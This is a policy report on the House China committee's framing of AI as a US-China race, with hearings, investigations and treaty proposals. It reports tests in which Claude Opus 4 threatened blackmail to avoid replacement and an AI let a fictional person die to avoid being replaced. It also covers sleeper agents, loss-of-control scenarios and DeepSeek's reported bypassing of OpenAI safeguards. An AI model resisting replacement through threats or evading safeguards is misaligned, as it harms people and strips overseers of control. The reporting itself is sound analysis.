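# The House China Committee's "AI race" framing and its critics

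## The committee and its case for winning the AI race

The House Select Committee on China is a panel of the US House of Representatives that investigates the conduct of China's government and recommends policy to Congress. Its official title refers to "strategic competition" with the Chinese Communist Party. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of its main subjects. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, presents AI development as a race between the United States and China that one side will win. Critics of this framing include people who work on AI safety and arms control, who fear that two racing governments will build systems nobody can control. Some analysts doubt that the two countries are running the same race, and other critics find the committee too hawkish. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, wants the United States to stay ahead but also proposes an AI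 treaty with China.

### How the committee works

The House created the committee in January 2023 under Republican Speaker Kevin McCarthy. Its first chairman, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, promised to win a "new Cold War" before the committee had held a hearing (Harris, 2023, *GOP pick to lead House China committee*). Moolenaar took over in 2024, when Gallagher left Congress. The ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party, was Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois until January 2026, when Khanna, of California, replaced him.

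The committee cannot amend or pass bills. As Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), it has no formal jurisdiction and holds no markups, the sessions in which an ordinary committee rewrites a bill and votes on it. It can call witnesses, ask companies for documents, publish what it finds and press other committees to act. Doshi and Wessel credit it with, among other things, giving Congress a head start on rules for American investment in China. An earlier history, ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024), went further and judged that the committee's most consequential achievement might be a more confrontational China policy overall. Because the committee has influence mainly through persuasion, how it describes the problem matters a good deal.

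### Export controls, distillation and open-weight models

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. The House Select Committee on China explains in its April 2026 investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, that the controls are narrower than many people assume. Nvidia may not sell China its newest Blackwell chips, but it may sell the older H200 with a licence, which BIS grants case by case, and chips that fall just under the performance limit, such as the L20. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip, have stayed out of China since 2019, but most Chinese factories can still buy the next best kind. The rules also apply to the chip rather than its user, so a Chinese company that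 cannot import a chip can rent time on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models. American companies forbid customers from doing it to build competing products, and the committee complains that Chinese developers do it anyway, through false accounts.

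An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes weights as the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information. A company that downloads them can run the model on its own servers without paying the developer or sending it any data. Developers of fully open-source models also release their code and training data.

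### The argument

Moolenaar made the case in full at a hearing on 25 June 2025. "We are in a new Cold War," he said, and he put AI at the centre of it, according to the transcript of the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He compared the contest to the space race, with algorithms, computing power and data in place of rockets. He argued that the country that leads in AI may well decide the future balance of power, because the technology will shape the economy, the military and diplomacy for decades.

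Moolenaar also based his case on the character of the rival. He asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead AI, and called DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, a weapon for authoritarian control. He gave more detail seven months later in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026). Citing research from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, he wrote that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation offices had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models, and that police forces were building them into surveillance systems. The military uses he listed as already under way are fairly routine, and he described the more alarming ones, in command and intelligence, as still being tested.

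The committee also argues that China depends on American technology, because it cannot yet make the best chips in quantity and its developers rely on American models for what they cannot work out themselves. Moolenaar concludes that the United States should cut off China's access to both while building faster at home. He asked for "airtight export controls" and for legislation that would require advanced chips to report their location.

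The committee's case depends mainly on the claim that China relies on foreign technology, but the committee has not been consistent about this. In April 2025 it called DeepSeek a warning that China could innovate rapidly despite American efforts to stop it. A year later it wrote that without imported equipment, foreign chips and stolen model capabilities China "could not field a competitive AI industry". If the earlier judgement is right, denying China these inputs would delay it less than the later one implies.

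### DeepSeek, April 2025

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi jointly published the House Select Committee on China's report *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. The report called the company a profound threat to national security and made four charges against it, but the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

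On spying, DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that user data goes to China, where the law compels companies to share data with the state. Researchers at the cybersecurity firm Feroot Security also found links in the login page's code to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee acknowledged that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed", but left that caveat out of its summary.

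On censorship, the committee repeated a report that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses 85% of its answers on politically sensitive subjects. The finding is unsurprising, since Chinese rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values". It is also the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can ask the chatbot about Taiwan.

The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models, in breach of their owners' terms. It relied on statements from DeepSeek's competitors. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. It also reported finding its own models' phrasing in R1. OpenAI is well placed to know what happened on its own platform, but it has a commercial interest in the committee's conclusion.

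The charge about chips has the weakest support. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, but half of those were H20s, which the committee was then asking the government to put under export controls. The committee also noted that Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales had risen as China's fell, though less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue came from chips shipped to Singapore. It wrote that this "raises questions" about smuggling, which is fair, but the figures don't establish that smuggling happened. Singapore had meanwhile charged three people over illegal chip exports. In 2025 the committee named DeepSeek as the destination of those chips, but its 2026 account of the case mentions only China.

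Its recommendations included wider chip controls, more money for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, chips that verify their own location and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. It also recommended that national security agencies track China's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.

Nvidia replied, in a statement that Tech Policy Press published, that the US government tells American businesses what they can sell and where. The records the committee requested from Nvidia gave it stronger evidence than anything in the original report. Moolenaar's letter of January 2026 quotes Nvidia documents on how the company's engineers helped DeepSeek train a model in only 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip weaker than Nvidia's best. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, and he conceded that DeepSeek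 was on no blacklist and that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor. He argued that if Nvidia could not tell whether DeepSeek had military ties, no exporter can tell this about its customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said the previous summer that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips.

As committee members repeated their claims about DeepSeek, they dropped the caveats. *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on China, said the company had "likely" trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. At the June hearing, Moolenaar said that DeepSeek "used distilled U.S. models", and Krishnamoorthi said that it was sending American data straight to the Communist Party. In February 2026, Moolenaar said that Chinese companies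 had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026).

### What China buys and what it steals, April 2026

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* covers the whole supply chain, and its first half is in effect a criticism of Washington. In 2024, China spent $38 billion on products and services from the main foreign makers of chipmaking equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, China's share of sales in one product line at ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates lithography, rose from 26% to 70%. These purchases were largely legal. The H200 sales are also legal, under conditions set by a BIS rule of January 2026 that followed a decision by President Trump. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was setting up about 36,000 Blackwell-generation chips in Malaysia through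 a cloud company there.

The second half is about theft, and the committee admits to using "steal" in a broad strategic sense, since existing law does not clearly reach some of the conduct. The evidence runs from court judgments down to anonymous briefings:

- A federal jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports to a Chinese military university.
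- Prosecutors have charged a string of alleged smugglers. In one case, which has produced a guilty plea, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. The largest case, against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over $2.5 billion in equipment, was still only an indictment when the committee wrote.
- American AI companies have described distillation on their own platforms. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google reported a rise in such attacks too, but not only from China.
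- For the claim that DeepSeek has banned Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, the committee relies on press reports and an unnamed Trump administration official, who said the chips were "likely" there.

The smuggling is well documented. Large-scale distillation is too, if the companies' logs can be trusted. The committee's conclusion that China would have no competitive industry without smuggling and distillation is an inference, because nobody has measured how good Chinese models would be without American outputs.

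Most of the remedies are bills already before Congress. The MATCH Act would bar exports of key chipmaking tools to all of China instead of only to named factories, after an attempt to get allies to do the same. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a licence for every advanced AI chip bound for a country of concern, and the SCALE Act would tie export limits to what China can make for itself. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control cloud access the way it controls exports. To counter smuggling, the committee backs the Chip Security Act, which would require technical means of detecting diverted chips, and the STOP Shells Act, which would extend controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It also wants Congress to treat distillation through fraudulent accounts as industrial espionage, and BIS to consider blacklisting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

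### Two witnesses and one gap

The committee held a hearing on 16 April 2026, the day it published these findings, and two of the witnesses made better arguments for its position than those in its own reports.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, opened with "We are in a race". Alperovitch (2026) argued in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* that both countries have talent and money, so what separates them is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. His best evidence is a remark by DeepSeek's founder that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". Alperovitch told the committee that selling China such chips now would be like selling rockets to the Soviet Union in 1962, and he wanted no licences for advanced chips at all. He acknowledged that controls will not hold without allies, because the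 US share of China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025.

Alperovitch also explained why an AI race might have a finish line, which Moolenaar left vague in his speeches. He said that AI systems will at some point begin to meaningfully speed up their own improvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that the first country to get there "will enjoy a compounding advantage that may never be closed". He gave no argument in his statement for why the advantage would last. If he is right, a lead of a few months could be worth a great deal, but if others can catch up after that point as they did before it, the AI race looks more like ordinary industrial competition.

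Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, called China a "fast-following adversary". Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady margin, and in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) took that steadiness as a sign of copying. He reasoned that independent inventors would sometimes jump ahead or fall far behind, while a copier would always be slightly behind. He added that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

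Both observations have other explanations. A country might also trail steadily because it has fewer chips or because its engineers read the leaders' published research. Text written by ChatGPT is all over the web, so any model can pick it up in training. Mahmood himself granted that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. To the extent that the gap comes from compute, as Alperovitch held, policing false accounts will do little to widen it, and chip controls will achieve less than hoped to the extent that Chinese developers are copying.

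Mahmood's testimony also raises a problem for the committee's advice to build faster, because he warned that American companies probably cannot protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence. When Khanna asked him about distillation, he said, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on China, that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Communist Party decides to steal them. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model without paying to train it. In Mahmood's view, American spending on AI was therefore likely already helping Beijing's plans, and a faster American programme without better security would help them more.

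### Chinese models in American companies, November 2026

The third investigation covers the opposite flow, in which China gives its models away. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee published a joint report on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the two Republican chairmen, had spent seven months on it and obtained records from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

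The chairmen compare the danger to that posed by Huawei. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned against equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but small American phone carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, since anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

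Airbnb told the investigators that it uses adapted versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families with costs of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no agreement with them. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Most of the spying charge in the DeepSeek report therefore doesn't apply to models hosted this way, because that report was about an app that sends data to Chinese servers.

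Other risks remain. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own machines and found that the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. Moolenaar had cited the test in January, along with CrowdStrike's admission that it could not tell why this happened. Whether the cause was sabotage or an accident of training, a company using the model would get the flawed code. The chairmen also point to Zhipu, a blacklisted Chinese developer. An American AI company found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model whose maker had withheld it from general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Barring American companies from using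 Chinese models would not reduce this danger.

The chairmen have documents to support their account of Beijing's motives. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written of cheap exports that bind users to Chinese technology. Some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The prediction that China will act as a group to exploit American dependence goes further, and rests on a report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

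Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen make 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for disclosing where a model comes from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure. None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, welcomed the report and blamed companies that put low cost ahead of security. The chairmen concede that no American developer offers a model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

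### From shared framing to an uncertain future

Until 2026 both parties used the language of the race. Krishnamoorthi co-signed the DeepSeek findings, and at the June 2025 hearing he and Moolenaar announced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. He ended his opening statement there with "That is how America wins". He differed from Moolenaar on how to win, wanting more research grants and an end to deporting the immigrants on whom American AI depends, and he was preparing a bill on AGI safety. Khanna, too, took distillation seriously, asking witnesses in April 2026 whether it was the main illicit route to American AI. He now proposes a treaty, which is a larger departure than Krishnamoorthi's.

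The committee is not permanent, and whether it will continue is undecided. The Democrats won the House in the November 2026 midterm elections. On 9 November, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar appealed for the committee's renewal, citing its bipartisan record and the "high-stakes technology competition in AI". Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026) reported on 22 November that Gregory Meeks, the Democrat likely to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to fold the select committee's work into that one.

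Doshi, a former Biden White House official, and Wessel would keep the committee but change its name, rhetoric and purpose. They want it to spend more time on rebuilding American strength and to look for ways to cooperate with China on problems that neither country can solve alone, including AI. Several Democratic foreign policy groups that once opposed the committee now also want to keep it. As of late November, the Democrats had not announced a decision. The new majority will decide when Congress convenes in January 2027.

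## The AI safety and arms-control objection

Khanna's treaty proposal rests on an argument that people who work on AI safety and arms control make against technology races in general. Making an advanced AI system safe takes time. Developers have to test it, look for behaviour they didn't intend, and sometimes retrain it or hold it back. If the American and Chinese governments each believe the other is close behind, each has a reason to cut that work short. If one of the hurried systems then escaped control, so that people could no longer correct it or shut it down, it would endanger both countries, and finishing first would not protect the country that built it.

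Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Washington Examiner op-ed *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump and Xi to sign a treaty for this reason, saying "reckless competition" raised the odds of losing control of AI. Khanna made the same point in letters to three Chinese AI companies that month. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he wrote, according to *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS.

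The argument depends on two premises, that safety work slows a developer down and that an escape is reasonably likely. If an escape is very unlikely, the first country to arrive gets most of the benefits Moolenaar describes. A treaty also wouldn't remove all of the pressure, since American companies race each other too.

### A two-country example

Whether talk of a race makes things worse depends on what each country wants. The example below uses made-up payoffs, in which higher numbers are better. Two countries each choose to race or show restraint without knowing the other's choice.

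| The country | Its rival | Payoff if it most wants to win alone | Payoff if it prefers mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

A country that most wants to win alone gets 4 if only it races, 3 if neither side races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so the country races. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance doesn't help, because even a country that believes its rival's sincere promise to hold back can still get 4 by racing.

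If both governments come to believe that a system built in a hurry may escape, the payoff for racing alone falls to 2 and the others stay the same. Each would then like mutual restraint best, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint earns 3p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. A country that puts the chance at 60% expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races, even though its goals are the same.

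Rhetoric can matter in this version, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Speeches about a new Cold War might push a rival's estimate below one half, and credible assurances might push it back up. The starting point in 2026 was not encouraging. A week before Xi's visit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described two governments that each saw the other as the problem.

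Countries could also escape the prisoner's dilemma without trusting each other. If inspectors could reliably catch a country racing alone, and the penalty were two points, the 4 in the table would become a 2 and the game would become a stag hunt. This is why arms-control advocates care so much about enforcement.

No one can look up a real government's payoffs, and people on the committee have described both games. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said in June 2025 that the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Anyone who believes that, and thinks the system would stay under control, will want to win alone, but one of the witnesses that day thought everyone might lose.

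### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Mark Beall runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told the House Select Committee on China that the United States is in two races with China, according to the committee's transcript. One is the familiar rivalry for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, with AI as the new tool. The other is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people may lose control of very advanced systems.

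Beall took a hawkish position, calling for tighter chip enforcement, deregulation and a military "twice as lethal at half the cost". But he also asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. If very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider "a narrow dialogue with China" on reducing the danger, and if the two sides could work out how to verify compliance, they might discuss limits on superintelligence. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) said more bluntly that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States may need a treaty.

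He also gave the committee a decent answer to the safety objection while responding to a question about state AI laws. He said that relative speed is what counts in a race, so America can accelerate, slow China down and keep its margin. A large margin helps safety because a country that is two years ahead can spend a year on testing and still lead, which a country two weeks ahead cannot do. On this view, chip controls and caution support each other, but only if the leader uses some of its lead for testing. It is less likely to do that if it treats every month as decisive.

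Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called winning the race "necessary, but not sufficient", because "we have to get safety right". He described an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some trials, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark stressed that the set-up was extreme and that nobody had seen this in real use, but he said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, as early as late 2026.

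From this Clark concluded that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China", and he recommended tighter chip controls and more federal testing. The first claim is optimistic, given what he had just described. The second supports denying China chips, but it is just as good a reason to talk to China about testing, and he did not recommend such talks.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested that safety and speed conflict. Clark disagreed, saying that carmakers had enlarged their market by adding seat belts and airbags, and that so far he saw no trade-off in AI either. Johnson then asked Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down. "Absolutely," Mahnken said. He worried more that Americans would become preoccupied with everything that might go wrong,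 and he suspected, without giving evidence, that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks.

Mahnken, the more hawkish of the two, thus agreed with the safety objection's premise that caution slows development, but drew the opposite conclusion. If Clark is right about the trade-off, racing needn't erode safety and much of the objection fails. But Clark wavered later in the hearing. When Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks, Clark replied that the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible. He said it was too early to require such checks and that experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

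Mahnken also raised a danger unrelated to superintelligence. He argued that Chinese commanders treat war as a science and might wrongly believe that AI had found them the perfect plan for taking Taiwan. That belief could lead them into a war without helping them win it. An American lead in AI would not prevent this mistake.

Several members asked directly about loss of control, though most framed it as part of the AI race. Krishnamoorthi played a clip he introduced as from *The Matrix* and spoke of a rogue AI army. He said that no one, American or Chinese, should release AGI before knowing it is safe, and that his planned AGI Safety Act would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. In the same statement, he warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. He also got Clark to confirm that in another Anthropic test, an AI system had let a fictional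 person die to avoid being replaced.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought domestic rules would not be enough and wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI. He asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable. Mahnken answered that the world was "so far from that", because nobody knows how AI will develop, and preferred that America lead its allies towards a democratic approach. Moulton partly agreed, saying it would be hard to regulate from behind. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country that lost control, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with. Her question was probably the morning's best test of the race framing, but she had run out of time and asked for written answers.

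Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems will soon be able to do their own research and development. He asked how America could use this while keeping it from China, and what red line the Chinese must not cross. Clark said that you wouldn't want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its successor. Beall put the red line at the point where an AGI-level system can build its own successors, which is where, he said, "the danger starts". That line would apply equally to an American laboratory, although Moran had asked about China. Moran agreed that it was critical, and added that "we have to win this race".

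Safety advocates praised the hearing for taking AGI seriously but criticized it for spending most of its time on a conclusion it had assumed. Members repeatedly said that America must win without defining winning, and often treated market share and superintelligence as the same goal. The witnesses' description of China also weakens the case for racing. Mahnken called China a fast follower that improves on other people's inventions. If so, faster American progress gives China more to copy and may simply speed up China too. Critics also disliked Clark's answer to Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, who asked whether he should worry about the blackmail result. Clark told him no, because companies do this research and publish it. Publishing the result informs people about the problem but doesn't fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and another way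 afterwards. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" are very hard to find and that testing one model for them would take an Anthropic team about a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

### Khanna's treaty

Khanna was interested in an agreement before he became ranking member. He travelled to China in September 2025 with three other House members and said afterwards that the delegation had focused on international AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026). A year later he made such an agreement the centre of his China policy.

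On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to host Xi, Khanna convened a shadow hearing, an unofficial session that the minority party holds without the chairman's authority. The House Select Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) announced it as a virtual hearing calling for a US-China agreement to pace AI development and address shared risks such as loss of control. One witness, Miriam Vogel of the AI governance group EqualAI, agreed with Clark on the trade-off. She testified that good governance doesn't slow innovation, and cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). On the same day, all eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic with Xi, a request that stopped well short of endorsing a treaty.

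Khanna set out five principles for that treaty:

- a global pause on recursive self-improvement
- a global pause on AGI
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory auditing
- verification strong enough to ensure that Beijing keeps to the rules

The list leaves some hard terms undefined. Khanna has explained AGI as AI that "exceeds human capabilities", while the summary of Khanna (2026), *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, refers to a pause on superintelligence. A treaty would have to specify which one it covers, since developers may reach one well before the other. It would also have to distinguish an AI system that improves itself from one that helps engineers write code. Kill switches pose a more practical problem, because a company can shut down a model on its own servers but not an open-weight model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded, and Chinese developers release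 many of their models this way. The diplomacy of 2026 has begun to test whether inspectors could verify any of this.

The same month, Khanna asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American laboratories in a commitment to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing down until safeguards could catch up. None of them answered by his deadline of 22 September. IANS reported that he then wrote to their chief executives again, asking whether they were working on self-improving systems, when they expected to reach AGI or superintelligence, whether they had kill switches, how they tested models before release, and whether they would accept independent inspections. The letters also accused the companies of human rights abuses, censorship, support for China's military and illicit distillation, which was unlikely to encourage a friendly reply.

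Khanna told the companies that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty between governments. Others could equally take their silence as a sign that China won't cooperate, and in the stag hunt that belief is a reason to race. Three companies ignoring a foreign legislator is thin evidence of what their government would sign. Khanna seems to recognise this, because he separately asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to assess how well Xi and the Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks. He also asked how ready America was to respond if someone lost control of an advanced system, and wanted intelligence agencies to be able to monitor China's leading laboratories.

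At home, Khanna planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) described the ban as temporary and as part of wider legislation on the AI industry. The bill is easier to pass than a treaty in that it doesn't need China's agreement, but it also wouldn't bind China. If only the United States had a ban, it would be in the bottom row of the table, restraining while its rival races. Someone who mainly fears the escape of an American system might accept that, but the committee's hawks presumably would not. A treaty is meant to avoid the choice between restraining alone and racing.

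### Still racing

Khanna still uses the language of the race. On 3 December 2026, he held a second shadow hearing on AI, about cyberattacks and other risks. The three witnesses were Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction; Ben Angel Chang, who leads the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

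Khanna told the hearing that losing to China would be "an economic and national security nightmare", according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). He argued that if Chinese models became the default, Congress could no longer regulate and tax AI to protect jobs, and Chinese-style surveillance would become the global norm. Most of this is consistent with Moolenaar's position, but Khanna differs in holding that winning doesn't remove the danger. He warned that if America simply accelerates, millions of people will lose their livelihoods and terrorists or other non-state groups could develop biological weapons. He called his alternative "competing with common sense".

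These positions are compatible if Beall was right that there are two races and the treaty would stop only the race to superintelligence. But the same laboratories, chips and models serve both, so a pause would also affect the commercial race and might freeze America's lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. This threat resembles the two-point penalty in the example. If Salib is right, Khanna may eventually have to choose between a treaty and a guaranteed American lead.

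Khanna concedes that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, and in December he proposed three areas for faster action, starting with protecting the internet. He said American models mostly have better safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while anyone can download Chinese models that have fewer. He cited a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a network of AI-controlled machines could bring down the internet in as little as six months. Khanna argued that a crash of critical infrastructure would hurt China as much as America. This is a more promising basis for a deal than superintelligence, because Beijing can see its own interest in working networks without accepting any theory about future AI.

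Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has pursued a similar aim by hosting a panel of American and Chinese researchers on AI safety at the Capitol. Improve the News' *Sanders hosts US-China AI safety panel at Capitol* (2026) includes both the criticism that Sanders would let Beijing shape America's AI future and hand China a competitive advantage, and the reply that the people building AI admit they may not be able to control it. Sanders also arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, and the AI risk researchers Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to give senators a private, bipartisan briefing on 16 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

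Moolenaar and Khanna still work together on other subjects. The House Select Committee Democrats' *Media* (2026) lists a joint investigation of the stock brokerage Webull in October and a joint request to the Air Force in November about its institute for studying Chinese aerospace. Neither the Democrats' announcements of the September hearing nor IANS's report on the letters includes a reply from Moolenaar or any other committee Republican to the treaty idea.

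## Critics who dispute the race picture or call the committee hawkish

Moolenaar and Khanna disagree about how to compete with China on AI, but neither doubts that the contest exists. Other critics think the committee has misread China, suspect the motives of those who promote the idea of a race, or object to how the committee treats people with Chinese ties. These objections are independent. China could be racing for AGI while the committee treats Chinese students unfairly, and a company could promote an accurate account of China for selfish reasons.

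### What China is trying to build

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified on 16 April 2026, at the same hearing as Alperovitch and Mahmood. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), he told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not trying to reach AGI. Chinese companies have fewer chips and less money than American ones, so they concentrate on making models cheap to run, getting people to use them and putting AI into robots and vehicles. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan said that if the competition depended only on compute and a race to AGI, the United States would have a decisive advantage.

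The House Select Committee on China has evidence of Chinese ambition, but little of it concerns AGI. In its April 2026 investigation, the committee cited Xi's call a year earlier for China to master core AI technologies and build hardware and software that it completely controls. It also quoted Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that importing chips helps China catch up and perhaps end up "even taking the lead". Both remarks show that China wants independence and leadership, but not that it expects a single breakthrough to decide the contest.

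*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the fullest case that Beijing has other priorities. China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state AGI programme would need.

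But the critics' case is stronger on Beijing's plans than on Chinese companies. Private companies lead the pursuit of AGI in the United States too, and Transformer itself quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Government plans are therefore a poor guide to what laboratories are doing. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Transformer adds Zhipu. Chan also said that Chinese laboratories are working on coding and on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. A system would need those skills to help build its successor, whatever its developer calls the goal.

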